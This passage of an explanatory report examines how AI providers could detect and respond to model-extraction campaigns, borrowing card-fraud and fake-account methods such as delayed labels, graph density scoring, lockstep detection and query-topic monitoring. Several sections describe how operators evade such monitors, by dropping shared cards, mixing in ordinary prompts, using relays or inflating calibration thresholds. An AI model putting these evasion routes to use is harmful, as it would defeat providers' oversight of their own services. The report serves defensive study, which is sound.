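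The researchers also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives less weight to over-represented kinds of cases. It made the classifier trained on investigators' labels worse, reducing the share of fraudulent cards from 32% to 26%. The over-represented cases were the likely frauds, so the correction gave less weight to the most useful examples.

### Fraud changes while the labels are on their way

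Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns a classifier has learned. Cardholders spend differently during holidays, and thieves find new methods. The first and last rows of the table show one effect. Both classifiers had complete labels for about a week of payments, but one week was more recent. Using the older week reduced the share of fraudulent cards from 30% to 25%.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a more abrupt change by joining payments from non-consecutive months. The share of fraudulent cards fell by 12.5% for the classifier that used only late labels and by 7.7% for the pair of separate classifiers. Ordinary drift was sometimes mild. With a 15-day delay, a classifier that was never retrained found 23 fraudulent cards a day in the 2014–2015 data, compared with 24 for one retrained daily on late labels. In data from 2013, the figures were 20 and 24.

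### Learning from payments that have no label

Several companies now train a model on unlabelled payment histories first, so that it needs fewer labels later. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the financial company Revolut trained its PRAGMA model on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers. Visa has a similar model, which *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes as useful for detecting abnormal behaviour, among other things.

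Ant's method splits each customer's history into an older part and a newer part. Given the older part, the model must pick the matching summary of later behaviour from candidates with similar numbers, amounts and timing of payments. If the candidates were random, the model could often choose correctly based only on how active the customer was, so it would be less likely to learn finer patterns, such as switching to another card minutes after a refusal.

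Han and colleagues tested this on a digital wallet business by measuring how much of the fraud fell in the riskiest 0.5% of payments. In a single comparison using a tenth of the labels, the model caught 24.6% of fraud with similar candidates and 5.6% with random ones. In the main test, a model pretrained this way caught an average of 27.8% of fraud after training on 76 labelled frauds. The same network without pretraining caught 10.4% after training on all 732.

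Ant then ran a live experiment from June to October 2026, with 28.2 million payments randomly divided among three systems. For the first eight weeks, the systems scored payments to small and medium-sized merchants without intervening, so that chargebacks would show which were fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that the new system scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for the older system. When the systems began making decisions, the chargeback rate by value was 28% lower with the new one (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%).

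Ant's own staff ran this test. In the second stage, they counted chargebacks only 11 to 83 days after the payments, so many were probably still to come. It is also unclear exactly what they tested. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes a payment-history model with 93 million parameters, while *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* attributes the same results to a system with about 7 billion that also uses other data. The smaller model may be part of the larger system, but outsiders can't tell how much each part contributed to the results. Even so, a randomized trial with real chargebacks is much stronger evidence than anything available for extraction detectors.

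### When is a flag worth its cost?

A score leads to an action only if someone sets a threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the company flags the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) · C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

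p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP

Rearranging gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a needless call to a cardholder costs $5 and a missed fraud costs $400, the company should call whenever the probability of fraud is above 5/405, or about 1.2%, even though a payment just above that threshold is almost certainly legitimate. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. The rule requires real probabilities, so it would fail badly with uncorrected scores from a model trained on a balanced set.

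In practice, companies may not have enough investigators to follow it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that methods that weight each fraud by its amount can produce many false alarms, and that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are wrong. Their system therefore sends investigators a fixed number of the riskiest cases. Ant's system intervenes on a fixed 0.5% of payments, because interventions also inconvenience legitimate customers.

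For a model provider, a false alarm may instead cost more than a missed case. Suppose that wrongly closing a business customer's account costs $19,000 in lost revenue, and leaving a campaign account open costs $1,000. The provider should then close an account only if the probability of extraction is above 95%. A less drastic response would have a lower threshold, because its false alarms would cost less.

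The harm of a miss is also hard to define for one account in a large campaign. Closing that account may prevent almost no extraction if the operator can move its requests to the others. The rule makes more sense if the provider applies it to the whole group and compares the harm of the campaign with the harm of closing every account in it.

### How rare fraud fills the queue with honest customers

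A detector that seems accurate may still miss a 95% precision threshold. In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 collude in extraction. A detector with 90% recall catches 4,500 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 honest accounts. Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flagged accounts are colluding, so its precision is 31%.

| Colluding accounts | False-positive rate | Colluders flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
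|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 82%. But with only 500 colluders, the improved detector's precision falls to 31%. A provider that drives most campaigns away should therefore expect a larger share of its remaining alarms to be wrong.

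To reach 90% precision with 500 colluders, the detector could flag only 50 honest accounts, or about one in 20,000. Such a low rate would be difficult to measure, because in a test on 20,000 accounts known to be honest, the provider would expect only one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate.

### What replaces the chargeback at a model API?

A bank can reasonably assume that a payment is legitimate if nobody has disputed it for several months. A model provider can infer much less from a lack of complaints, because it has no cardholders to report what its investigators miss. If it made the same assumption, it would label every undiscovered extraction campaign as honest, and might train its detector to ignore similar accounts.

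There are partial substitutes, but each covers only some of the cases.

| Source of labels | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Card disputes | Someone paid for the account with a stolen card | Campaigns that use valid cards |
| Bait prompts sent through a suspected relay | The account forwards other people's requests | Relays the provider hasn't found, and what happens to the answers |
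| Investigation of flagged accounts | Extraction that resembles known cases | Campaigns that the detector doesn't flag |
| Investigation of randomly chosen accounts | An estimate of how common extraction is | Campaigns whose accounts look ordinary even to an investigator |

Investigating accounts at random would reduce the bias most, but it would take up a lot of investigators' time. With 5,000 colluders among a million accounts, investigators would find about five in a random sample of 1,000. With 500 colluders, there would be a 61% chance of finding none. The provider could instead sample more of the high-scoring accounts and give each of them less weight in the estimate. This would still take time away from the most suspicious cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought that card investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine.

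Ant's scoring-only period wouldn't work as well for a provider either. While Ant waited, chargebacks showed it which payments were fraudulent. While a provider waits, the extractor keeps collecting answers, and the provider may still get no labels. Late labels could also be out of date, because a campaign can start switching to a new model within a day, as MiniMax's did.

### A simulated test of extraction labels

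No provider has published a labelled dataset of abusive traffic, so *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulates one for an imaginary AI company. The program generates ordinary customers and eight kinds of malicious account, including distillation accounts. It also simulates the company's responses and the labels its staff would eventually have.

Lee assumes in the simulation that staff label only 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of 90 days. The operational labels, which the company would use day to day, also contain errors. Some honest customers count as malicious because the company wrongly suspended them, and some attackers count as honest because nobody caught them.

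Lee trained a detector on the operational labels and measured its AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Lowering a detector's threshold usually increases recall and reduces precision. The curve plots precision at each level of recall, so the area under it is the average precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the base rate. The table shows how the same detector performed against three sets of labels.

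| Labels used for the test | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels from the simulator | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% | 77% |
| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% | 36% |
| Operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% | 36% |

The detector looks nearly perfect against the true labels but mediocre against the operational ones. When it correctly flagged an attacker the staff had missed, this counted as a false alarm under the operational labels. Lee concludes that a company may greatly underestimate its detector. But a real company would see only the 0.313, and would need better labels to tell whether its detector was good or bad.

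The study also shows why the threshold matters. Lee first assigned each session to its most probable category. Because about 98% of sessions were benign, this almost never identified distillation, even though the detector ranked distillation sessions well. The F1 score for distillation, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00. Lee then counted a session as benign only if the detector gave that category a probability of at least 95%, and otherwise compared each attack's probability with a separate threshold. This raised the F1 score for distillation to 0.65 but lowered it for some other attacks.

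### What simulated data can show

In a simulation the true labels are known, so a researcher can add errors to them and measure the effect. Lee's study is therefore useful evidence that poor labels can make a good detector look bad. It can't show what share of real campaigns the detector would catch, because Lee chose how the attackers behave. For example, the detector's second most important feature was how much of the subject range an account had covered, and Lee had programmed distillation accounts to cover that range systematically. Lee acknowledges that the test may be partly circular.

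The simulated campaigns also differ from those that providers have disclosed. The simulated ones average about 12 accounts, and an active distillation account sends about 130 requests a day. OpenAI's July case involved thousands of accounts that averaged about two requests a day each. Lee's distillation accounts also work through subjects systematically, while a relay may forward real people's questions on any subject.

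The simulator may also make label errors too easy to handle, because a distillation account's chance of being labeled and the labeling delay don't depend on how well it imitates an honest customer. In reality, the best-disguised accounts would probably be the least likely to be labeled. A detector trained on such labels could miss the same accounts, and neither the operational labels nor the investigators' labels would reveal the mistake.

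In card fraud research, simulated and real results can differ widely. When Ant's larger system flagged the riskiest 0.5% of payments, it caught 83% of fraud in a synthetic dataset from IBM but 30% in the live experiment. The two tests involved different kinds of payment, so the gap isn't all due to simulation, but a provider would be unwise to rely on the synthetic result.

Researchers can at least state which parts of a simulation have no basis in data. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, notes that no public figure supports one of its rates, which could affect its results. This is the share of victims' transfers that go to a recipient who already has a fraud marker, about 40% in the simulation. Another weakness is that a single feature, the number of payments a recipient received in the past year, separates fraudulent from legitimate transfers with an AUC of 0.986. If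 that feature is less informative in reality, a detector that relies on it will do worse.

### Scoring sign-ups and free trials

AI companies can already buy card-fraud scoring for their own payments. One group of merchants in Ant's tests included AI services along with shops, airlines and other businesses, but Han and colleagues gave no separate result for the AI services.

The same approach can extend to accounts that haven't paid yet. Stripe's *Real-time API abuse prevention for SaaS and AI platforms* recommends checking a new account's device, network address and email before giving it trial credits. It also suggests watching for a sudden rise in disposable email addresses and for new accounts that request credits immediately without looking at anything else. Customers with higher-risk signals would have to confirm an email address or phone number, or wait for a person to review their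 account.

The payment company Stripe describes its fraud detector, Radar, on a page that is partly an advertisement. The page gives a hypothetical example of an attack that creates 100 accounts a minute for 20 minutes, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate for sign-ups. Stripe says Radar learns from actual payment disputes, which are good labels for stolen cards. A free trial involves no payment to dispute, so a company would need another way to check whether the score was right.

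Sign-up scoring also happens before the account has done anything. Stripe warns that some operators create accounts and leave them idle until they have passed the early checks. Ant sees a related tactic, account warming, in which someone builds up a history of routine payments before misusing the account. A provider therefore needs to keep scoring accounts after they open, and shouldn't give too much weight to an apparently normal history.

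## How are rings of linked accounts found?

A score for a single account leaves out what the account has in common with others. An operator can give each account a plausible name and a modest number of requests, but cards, devices and network addresses cost money, so the operator often reuses them across accounts. A provider can record this reuse as a graph. Each account is a point (node), and so is each thing an account has used, such as a card, device or address. A line (edge) joins each account to each thing it has used. A ring then appears as a cluster, with many edges between a few accounts and a few cards.

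### Scoring a group by its shared links

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, describe a method for finding such clusters. They designed it to detect fake product reviews and purchased followers, so their edges join reviewers to products, or followers to the people they follow. The same calculation works for accounts and cards. In its simplest form, the score of a group S is:

Density(S) = number of edges inside S / number of nodes in S

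Suppose six accounts have each used the same three cards. The group has 18 edges and 9 nodes, so its density is 18/9 = 2. Twenty unrelated accounts with one card each have 20 edges and 40 nodes, so their density is 20/40 = 0.5.

FRAUDAR's density rises with the size of a ring and avoids the problems of two simpler measures. The number of edges is always highest for the whole graph, and the share of possible edges that exist is 100% for any customer with a single card. If sixty accounts had all used the same three cards, their FRAUDAR density would be 180/63, or about 2.9.

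A provider can't score every possible group, because even the 26 accounts and 23 cards in this example form more than 500 trillion. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, always the one with the fewest remaining edges. It records the density after each removal and returns the densest group it found. The whole graph has 38 edges and 49 nodes, a density of 0.78. FRAUDAR removes the unrelated accounts and their cards first, which leaves the ring, with a density of 2. Removing one of the ring's accounts would lower the density to 15/8, or about 1.9, so FRAUDAR returns the whole ring.

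This shortcut can miss the densest group, but the group it returns is at least half as dense. To see why, let D be the density of the densest group. Every node in that group has at least D edges inside it, because removing a node with fewer would make the group denser. When FRAUDAR first removes one of these nodes, every other node still in the graph has at least as many edges as that one, and so at least D. Adding up the edges at each node counts every edge twice, so the density at that moment is at least D/2.

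### Popular nodes and camouflage

Some nodes have many edges for innocent reasons. Thousands of people may follow a singer, and thousands of employees may use one company's network address. FRAUDAR therefore gives each edge a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of accounts linked to the card or address on that edge. With natural logarithms, an edge to a card with six accounts has a weight of 0.42, and an edge to an address with 2,000 accounts has a weight of 0.13. A weight of 1/d would reduce the weight of busy nodes too much, because a card with a thousand accounts would then contribute the same total as a card with one.

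An edge's weight depends on the card, not the account, which protects the method against camouflage, where fraudsters link their accounts to popular, honest things to look normal. These extra edges lead out of the ring, so they don't change the number or weights of the edges inside it, and the ring's score stays the same. If the weight depended on how many edges an account had, fraudsters could lower the ring's score by adding more.

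This, together with the guarantee of at least half the maximum density, limits how much fraud can go unnoticed. Hooi and colleagues calculated the limit for TripAdvisor reviews, assuming that at least half of each promoted product's reviews were fake. If 50 fake accounts reviewed between 100 and 1,000 products, they could post fewer than 2% of the possible reviews before detection became certain.

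The FRAUDAR paper also tests its method on a sample of Amazon reviews with 200 fake accounts and 200 promoted products added. Once the fake accounts had posted at least 4% of the possible reviews, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95, with or without camouflage. This held even when the fraudsters used hijacked accounts with real review histories.

In a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR flagged a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The group contained 68% of all possible follows between the two sides. Reviewers examined a sample of 250 profiles from the group, mixed with other accounts so that they didn't know which ones FRAUDAR had flagged. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of accounts chosen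 at random. Some of the remaining accounts in the group may have bought or sold follows, since a fake follower's profile can look ordinary. But if Twitter had closed the whole group, it would have had no visible evidence against about half of the accounts.

The limit on undetected fraud doesn't carry over well to a model API. Someone who sells followers has to create edges in the graph, because they are the product. An extraction campaign needs only answers, and its accounts share cards and devices because sharing is cheaper. An operator who uses virtual cards and residential proxies, as in the Alibaba case, can replace the shared cards and devices fairly cheaply. If no two accounts in a campaign share anything the provider records, the graph contains no cluster to find.

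### Offices, universities and resellers

Honest customers can also form dense groups. The following invented examples show how they compare with the ring of six accounts.

| Group | What its accounts share | Density | Density with FRAUDAR's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty unrelated customers | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Office with 200 staff accounts | One address and one company card | 2.0 | 0.37 |
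| University with 5,000 student accounts | Four campus addresses | 4.0 | 0.47 |
| Ring of six accounts | Three cards | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Reseller with 200 client accounts | Three cards and two addresses | 4.9 | 0.92 |

Without the weights, the office looks as suspicious as the ring, and the university looks twice as suspicious as either. The weights correct both errors but don't clear the reseller, whose clients really do share payment cards and machines, so FRAUDAR would return the reseller first. A provider could verify the reseller, remove it from the graph and search again, but it would then miss any ring among the reseller's clients.

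Hooi and colleagues say more generally that a fraudulent group is unlikely to be found if it is much less dense than the densest normal groups in the graph. The method's sensitivity therefore depends partly on how densely connected the provider's honest customers are.

### Accounts that act in step

A provider can reduce coincidental matches by also checking whether accounts acted at about the same time. Facebook used this idea against purchased "likes", which make a business's page look more popular than it is. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behaviour as at least n users liking the same m pages, with all n likes on any one page falling within a set period. Each page has its own period, so the group may like one page in January and another in July. The deployed version also catches users who match on most but not all of the pages.

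Facebook kept its real limits secret, but the paper gives example limits of 20 users, five pages and one week. Suppose an operator with 1,000 accounts uses all of them to like four pages. If 20 of those accounts then like a fifth page in the same week, those 20 meet the definition. In effect, the definition sets a rate limit on the group instead of on each account, because the operator can add no more than 19 likes a week to each further page without meeting it, however many accounts it has.

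The calculation assumes that the operator uses every account on the first four pages, but the operator could instead divide the accounts among different pages. Nobody knows how many likes the best strategy would allow, because that number depends on a graph theory problem that has been open since 1951.

Finding every lockstep group exactly would take too long on a network of a billion users, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen likes and tries to grow a group around each. It alternates between adjusting the time periods to include more users and replacing pages with others that the same users liked together, until neither step helps.

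Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly. In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that it had flagged and found that all of them involved deceptive likes. Five groups consisted of fake accounts, and in 13 others malicious browser extensions had produced the likes. Most of the accounts in those 13 groups presumably belonged to real people who didn't know what their browsers were doing, so a check for fake accounts would have missed them.

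SynchroTrap, a later system at Facebook, covers actions that a user can repeat, such as uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, treat two actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within, for example, an hour of each other. The object might be a network address or the account that a user follows. The similarity of two users over a week is:

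Similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions by either user

Matched actions count once, so if two accounts each upload ten photos from one address and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is eight matches divided by 12 distinct actions, or 0.67. SynchroTrap then groups similar accounts and flags any group above a certain size. An account needs to resemble only one member to join a group, so two accounts in the same group may have little in common.

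In one month of live use on Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security staff checked a random sample and put its precision above 99%, but precision doesn't measure how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

Cao and colleagues suggest that fraudsters' accounts act at about the same time because fraudsters have few computers and their customers set deadlines. An extraction campaign may have similar constraints, but scheduled jobs also make honest API customers act at about the same time, sometimes through the same cloud gateway. A provider would do better to require a match on something scarcer than an IP address, such as a payment card.

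### Learning from neighbouring accounts

The formulas above are fixed in advance. A graph neural network instead learns from labelled cases which patterns of links suggest fraud. Each node starts with a list of features, such as an account's age and daily requests. The network then updates every node v several times:

New features of v = F(features of v, average features of v's neighbours)

The network learns the function F during training. After one update, a card's features reflect the accounts that have used it. After a second, each account's features also reflect the other accounts that used the card. An account with only a few requests may therefore get a high score if its card also paid for ten accounts with disposable email addresses.

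This flexibility has drawbacks. When a neural network averages over neighbours, links to honest nodes can dilute the suspicious ones, so FRAUDAR's guarantee against camouflage no longer applies. A customer who happens to share an address with a ring may also inherit part of the ring's score. The main drawback is that the network needs labels, and a model provider has few beyond those from campaigns it has already found.

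### Linking accounts by what they ask

A provider can still try to link accounts that share no card, device or address by comparing their prompts. Anthropic was able to link the accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the largest it has disclosed, because they all used the same fixed prompt. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider could do against more varied prompts. Like Khilar's timing study, it is a preprint with published code and predictions recorded in advance, and 74 of its 184 predictions failed.

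Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as a stand-in for API logs. The data identify users only by a scrambled network address, and Khilar treated each address as an account. A university or office might count as one account, and a person who switches networks might count as several. WildChat also records people chatting, whereas most API traffic comes from software.

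Khilar added a simulated campaign of 50 accounts to each test week. Each account sent about 33 queries, similar to an ordinary account, for a total of about 1,640 per campaign. Some campaigns used prompts from published training datasets, such as a large set of generated maths problems, and others used real users' prompts.

The detector works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts on similar subjects have similar numbers.
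2. The detector summarises each account's prompts and measures how they deviate from all traffic in the previous four weeks. The result is a vector, y, with a length and a direction.
3. It searches for a group of accounts whose vectors point the same way.
4. It scores the group by how strongly its prompts concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of each other. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all earlier weeks.

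The first version gave more influence to accounts with long vectors. This made it easy to mislead, because mixing ordinary prompts into a campaign shortens the vectors. Khilar's improved version compares only directions:

Similarity(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. If two accounts both ask about maths half the time, their vectors point in much the same direction, whatever else they ask.

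Khilar developed the detectors on one set of weeks, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. The table shows the share of those 17 weeks in which each version raised an alarm because of the added accounts.

| Accounts added to the week | First version | Directions only |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign with generated maths problems | 86% | 100% |
| The same campaign, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
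| Campaign with randomly chosen real prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Honest customer testing a model on maths problems from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

A third version that examined several candidate groups caught 97% of the maths campaigns. In the development weeks, FRAUDAR and tests of one account at a time each caught at most 1% of any campaign. But Khilar gave FRAUDAR a graph of accounts and topics, so this result doesn't show how well it would work with shared cards.

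The fourth row is the most troubling for a provider, because companies often test models on standard sets of questions and the detector can't distinguish this from extraction. The detector also caught campaigns that used questions written by people at least as often as campaigns that used generated questions. Khilar concludes that the method detects a coordinated shift in topic, whatever the reason.

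When the first version raised an alarm in the development weeks, between 94% and 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign. But it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so an investigator would have a reliable place to start but would still be missing most of the accounts.

The detector also considered only accounts with at least ten queries in a week. Most of the accounts in OpenAI's July spike wouldn't have qualified unless they were active on other days.

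### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users coordinate without meaning to. A homework deadline leads many students to ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector that looks for the most coordinated group will always find one. Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier B is the score that the most distinctive honest group stays below in 99% of weeks. The provider detects a campaign only if:

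Score of the campaign > B

The barrier depends only on honest traffic, so a provider can measure it without having found any campaigns. It can also change over time. Khilar compared the coordination of real accounts with the coordination that remained after their queries were randomly shuffled. Real accounts were 1.14 times as coordinated as shuffled ones in the earlier weeks and 2.22 times as coordinated in the later weeks.

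Suppose that honest groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

Share of campaign weeks detected ≤ α/π

With π = 10% and α = 1%, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. A more sensitive test would also flag the honest group more often, exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms.

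If the campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. The best possible test needs an average of about:

Weeks = ln(1/α) / D

D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. If D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and if a better disguise halves D, it takes about 18. The formula assumes that the campaign continues unchanged. In OpenAI's case, only four weeks passed between the first activity and the disruption, so a test this slow might detect the campaign too late.

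Relays may be impossible to detect this way. If a relay's accounts send the same mix of requests as ordinary customers, the provider has no difference to measure. A relay that combines many people's conversations in one account might still stand out because the subjects change abruptly. Khilar didn't simulate one, and considers this the most important remaining experiment.

The barrier may also explain why an earlier detector did worse on real traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* compares a window of 1,500 queries with past honest traffic. In the paper's tests, the detector falsely flagged 0.3% of honest windows and caught 59% of windows in which only 5% of queries came from an attacker. When Khilar adapted it to the WildChat weeks, it raised false alarms in 11.6% of them, even though the threshold was meant to allow 1%. The original test drew its honest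 windows from the same pool of queries as its reference data, whereas real users' topics shift together from week to week.

A campaign can raise the detection threshold, because the provider calculates it from past traffic that it assumes is legitimate. In one test, a campaign grew gradually during the calibration weeks, and the detection rate of the directions-only version fell from 98% to 32%. A 1% threshold depends on the highest 1% of past scores, so a fairly small number of contaminated weeks can set it. Khilar recommends keeping an older, frozen copy of the reference data and checking how the threshold changes over time.

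### What does a hidden campaign learn?

A campaign that avoids detection may have to collect less useful answers. Khilar tested this by training a small model on the data each simulated campaign would have obtained, then giving it 400 school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. Training on 3,000 queries from an easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Data from the best campaign that evaded every detector raised the score by only 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

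These are differences of a few dozen problems, from two training runs on a very small model. The answers also came from existing datasets rather than from a live model under extraction. When Khilar used a slightly larger model that already had some skill at maths, 100 prompts were enough to raise its score by about ten points, and disguising them caused no measurable loss. The labs named in the 2026 disclosures already have capable models, so their situation may be closer to this second case for some skills. A relay also avoids the trade-off, because its customers supply prompts that are both useful and natural.

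### Small campaigns in large populations

The campaigns in the main tests were unrealistically easy to find because their accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in a test week. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, a campaign of 50 accounts would make up only 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping its false alarms near the intended rate.

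Khilar built populations of up to 10,000 accounts by combining different weeks. With 50 campaign accounts among 10,000, the first version of the detector found nothing. The evidence was still there, because when Khilar applied the scoring formula directly to those 50 accounts, they always scored above the threshold. The detector missed them because it had picked other accounts to examine.

The version that examined several candidate groups could find almost all undisguised campaigns, even among 10,000 accounts. But Khilar set its threshold using the test data, which a provider couldn't do. With a threshold based only on earlier data, the false-alarm rate was 5% instead of the intended 1%. Combining weeks also breaks up honest groups that were active at the same time, so campaigns would probably be harder to find in a real population of this size.

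Searching is much easier if the provider already knows some of the accounts, as in the timing study. Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 accounts whose prompts were most similar in direction to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test again used idealised thresholds, and Khilar knew how large the campaign was. Only 35 campaign accounts were left to find, so if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 of them belonged to innocent users, even with full recovery.

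## What should follow a detection, and who pays for false alarms?

If a search adds 15 innocent users to a list of suspects, the harm depends on what the provider does with the list. An investigator would lose some time reviewing them, but automatically closing every account on the list would cut off 15 innocent customers. The response also affects how long the detector keeps working, because the people running the extraction can learn from it what to change.

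### What each response gives away

Blocking stops the loss at once if the detector is right, but the operator also learns that a disguise has failed. *Botnet sizes* (Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues) reports that scrapers of airline websites change their technical traits as soon as a protection service blocks them. Closing accounts has the same drawback, as the Alibaba campaign's move to a second pool showed.

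Card issuers often ask for more proof instead. Under 3-D Secure, a protocol for online card payments, the shop sends details of the payment to the bank that issued the card. The bank can approve a low-risk payment without interrupting the customer, or ask the customer to confirm a riskier one through the bank's app or with a one-time code. An honest cardholder can correct the detector's mistake within a minute, while a thief who has only the card number usually can't. But some honest customers give up on the purchase.

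A model provider can't do this for each request, because no person is there to answer. It can instead ask the account's owner to confirm a card or explain the usage while the owner's software keeps running. An extractor would keep collecting answers in the meantime, so the provider might also lower the account's usage cap until the owner replies.

Advertising networks can respond to fraud less visibly. Google left invalid clicks off the advertiser's bill and reported only a daily total, so a fraudulent publisher might notice lower earnings but wouldn't know which clicks had failed. A network can also correct its mistakes later, by refunding advertisers for fraud it missed or paying honest publishers the income they lost, so it can wait for better evidence. A model provider can refund the price of an answer but can't take the answer back. It therefore has more reason to act early, on weaker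 evidence, and will make more mistakes.

| Response | What the operator learns | Can the defender reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request or close an account | At once, that the disguise has failed | Yes, but the customer has already lost service |
| Lower a usage cap | That a limit applies, though perhaps not why | Yes, but the customer's work was delayed |
| Ask for more proof | That the case looked risky | The customer can do so by passing the check |
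| Leave a click off the bill | Little, until the payment arrives | Yes, by paying the publisher later |
| Serve a decoy | Nothing, if it is convincing | Only for future visits |
| Alter a model's answer | Nothing, if the change is subtle enough | No, the customer may already have used the answer |

The provider can also check a flagged exchange again without involving the customer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this for filters against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. For example, if it flags 5% of innocent exchanges and the second classifier wrongly confirms 2% of those, only 0.1% of innocent exchanges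 are refused. Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier against distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to issue a warning, limit access, suspend the account or close it when it suspects a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*.

### An airline website with false fares

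Chiapponi and colleagues tested a decoy with a company that runs booking systems for airlines. Calculating a fare is expensive, and airlines pay the company by the number of transactions, so they lose money on scrapers that check fares and never buy. One airline was receiving about a million requests a day, and its protection service classed 40% of them as bot traffic.

The researchers chose a group of requests that the service had flagged as suspicious, but with too little confidence to block. The requests shared a technical signature and came during the same 40 minutes each day, from roughly the same number of addresses each time. Almost none of the addresses was used to book a ticket, so the researchers could be fairly sure they wouldn't mislead real customers. From 7 January 2020, they redirected every request with this signature to a honeypot that imitated the airline's site. It returned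 stored fares and sometimes fares the researchers had deliberately changed.

Over 56 days, the honeypot received 22,991 requests from 13,897 addresses. About 88% of the addresses never sent more than one request a day, so a per-address rate limit would have been useless. The number and timing of requests changed little after the redirection. This suggests that the operator didn't notice the decoy, or at least didn't react to it, but *Botnet sizes* doesn't report whether the bots detected the changed fares.

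The requests stopped after 2 March, when the airline's home country introduced its first major travel restrictions of the pandemic. Chiapponi and colleagues think the operator no longer needed the fares. That would fit a business that sampled prices daily, such as an online travel agency or a data reseller, but they couldn't identify the operator. If the operator was passing the fares on, its customers would have received wrong prices too.

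Because the requests kept coming, the researchers could also study the operator's supply of addresses. They found that 4,460 of the addresses, or 32%, appeared on more than one day. If the operator had drawn at random from a pool of ten million, only about 20 would have. The researchers fitted several statistical models to the repeats and estimated a pool of between 20,000 and 60,000 addresses. Some proxy companies claimed to have more than 70 million, which would make a block list hopeless.

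This suggests that a website could list most of the addresses that one scraper uses. The proxy companies' claims could still be true, because a company might give each customer only a small part of its stock. Chiapponi and colleagues recommend redirecting listed addresses instead of blocking them, because the site can then keep watching and return visitors to the real pages if they stop behaving like bots. They searched the records of 17 other airlines and found that only five of the addresses had been used for bookings, none of which showed the bot signature. That is reassuring, but it doesn't count people who looked at fares without buying, and the study covers only one scraper.

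Cloudflare introduced a different kind of decoy, AI Labyrinth, in 2025. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site owner's wishes, it adds hidden links to the page that lead to a series of AI-generated pages, which are factual but unrelated to the site. The crawler wastes time and computing power on these pages. Cloudflare also uses the visit as evidence that the visitor is a bot, since a person is very unlikely to follow several invisible links in a row. It is unclear how much content AI Labyrinth protects in practice.

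The harm from a false alarm depends on the decoy. A person who gets AI Labyrinth by mistake still sees the ordinary page and probably never notices the hidden links, but one who gets the false airline site may plan a trip around a fare that doesn't exist.

### Should a provider alter its answers?

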